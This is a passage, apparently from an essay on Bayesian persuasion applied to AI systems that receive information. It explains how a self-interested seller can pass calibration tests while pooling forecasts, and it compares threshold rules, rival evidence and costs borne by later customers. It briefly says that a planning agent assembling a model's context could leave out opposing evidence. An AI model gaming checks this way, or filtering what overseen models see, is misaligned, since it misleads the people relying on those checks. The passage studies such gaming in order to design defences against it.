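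All these senders provide evidence under a commitment. If they could only make unverifiable claims, the seller would call every item good and the rival would call every item bad, so the customer would learn nothing. A designer of AI receivers would therefore need rivals with opposed interests, checkable evidence, and a way to get that evidence to the model. If a planning agent assembles the model's context, it can leave out the rival's evidence.

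### Checking forecasts against outcomes

A designer who logs what the seller told thousands of separate calls can test the seller's claims statistically. One standard test is *calibration*, which checks whether events that a forecaster gave a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time. In *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, Jain and Perchet (2024) work out how much a sender can gain while passing this test.

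In their model, the sender announces a probability in each period, and the outcome later becomes public. Let N(f) be the number of periods so far in which the forecast was f, and ω̄(f) the actual frequency of the event in those periods. After T periods, the sender passes if

Σ (N(f)/T) · |ω̄(f) − f| ≤ ε,

where the sum runs over all the forecasts it has used, the bars denote distance and the tolerance ε shrinks towards zero over time. While the sender passes, receivers take its forecast at face value. When it fails, it pays a penalty large enough to make failing unprofitable.

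The seller can pass the test with its usual policy. It announces "50%" for every good item and half of the bad ones, and "0%" for the rest. Half of the items in the first group are good and none of those in the second are, so both forecasts are perfectly calibrated. Customers buy every item with a forecast of 50%, and the seller gets its commitment payoff of 2/3. An honest seller that announced only "100%" and "0%" would pass it too, but earn half as much.

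Pooling works the same way when the sender is uncertain. In one of Jain and Perchet's examples, each day's weather matches the previous day's with probability 0.8. A truthful forecaster announces an 80% chance of rain after a rainy day and 20% after a dry one. The forecaster can instead announce 60% after two thirds of rainy days and one third of dry days, since (2/3) × 0.8 + (1/3) × 0.2 = 0.6, and 40% otherwise. These forecasts also pass the test. Forecasts of 100% and 0% fail because the weather sometimes changes. In general, a sender can merge truthful forecasts into less precise ones that match their average, but it can't make forecasts more precise than the truthful ones.

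Jain and Perchet prove that the sender's best payoff under the test equals its commitment payoff in the corresponding one-period problem. They apply this result to a financial platform whose users spend more time on it when its forecasts are vague. The platform knows that the true chance of a good market is either 5% or 95%, but for some preferences it does best by announcing 15% and 85%.

The calibration test protects receivers from some harm, because those who respond optimally to calibrated forecasts have no regret in the long run. The seller's customers break even, so they do no worse than if they had ignored the forecasts. But even a forecaster who knows nothing about the process can pass the test. The seller could do so by announcing "33%" for every item.

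The test protects the seller's customers less than a full record of perfectly accurate reviews, which holds the seller to 1/3. Jain and Perchet's receivers check only whether the seller's past forecasts were right on average, not whether it has a reason to be accurate today. Replacing the test with a mean-based learning rule isn't safer. In a four-action example, the change raises the sender's average payoff from 2 to about 2.55.

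Calibration is more useful when combined with a strict threshold. The threshold works only if the receiver's posterior is correct, and the calibration test makes the sender's stated probability correct on average. With a threshold of 0.8, the seller would have to announce "80%" for its good items and an eighth of its bad ones. The customer's gain would rise from 0 to 0.25, even if she didn't know the seller's policy.

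A designer could also score forecasts for sharpness, for instance by their average squared error. The seller's pooled forecasts score 0.17 and honest ones score 0, so this measure exposes the pooling. But to use it, the designer must know how well honest forecasts could score. In the weather example, the vague forecasts score 0.24 and the truthful ones 0.16, and someone who doesn't know how persistent the weather is can't tell whether 0.24 is the best possible score. Jain and Perchet leave open which tests make truthful forecasting the sender's best choice.

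### Costs that fall on successors

These protections all concern the quality of a customer's own decision, not the harm that decision does to later customers. The table compares two levels of this harm, 0.6 and 1.2 per purchase, assuming the seller follows its best policy in each case.

| Protection | Customer's own gain | Net gain to the group if the later cost is 0.6 | Net gain if it is 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
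| None, or a calibration test alone | 0 | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| Private review, right 70% of the time | 0.19 | −0.10 | −0.38 |
| Threshold of 0.8 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Threshold of 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.11 | −0.11 |
| Rival with opposed interests | 0.33 | 0.13 | −0.07 |

Better information reduces the damage by preventing purchases of bad items, but never by more than full disclosure would. Kolotilin and colleagues' working version includes a similar situation, in which a government decides which news outlets may publish. Each reader ignores how their choices, such as whether to emigrate, affect everyone else. The more the government cares about the average choice relative to readers' own welfare, the more outlets it shuts down.

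A decision rule is different because the designer can build the later cost into it. If each purchase costs later customers c, buying at belief μ is worth 2μ − 1 − c to the group, so the threshold should be at least

(1 + c)/2.

For a cost of 0.6, the formula gives a threshold of 0.8, the same as for the single customer who bore the later costs herself. A higher threshold does even better because it forces the seller to be more accurate. For a cost of 1.2, the formula gives 1.1, which is higher than any belief can be, so the program should never buy.

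The same formula gives a lower threshold when a receiver's action helps later receivers. If each purchase is worth 0.4 to later customers, c is −0.4 and the threshold falls to 0.3, below the prior. A program that required 0.8 everywhere would never be the first to try a new restaurant, and later diners would learn nothing about it.

The designer has to know c to set the threshold but can't learn it from the purchasing model's own record. Every forecast in that record could match the quality of the item sold even if every delivery added to the traffic.
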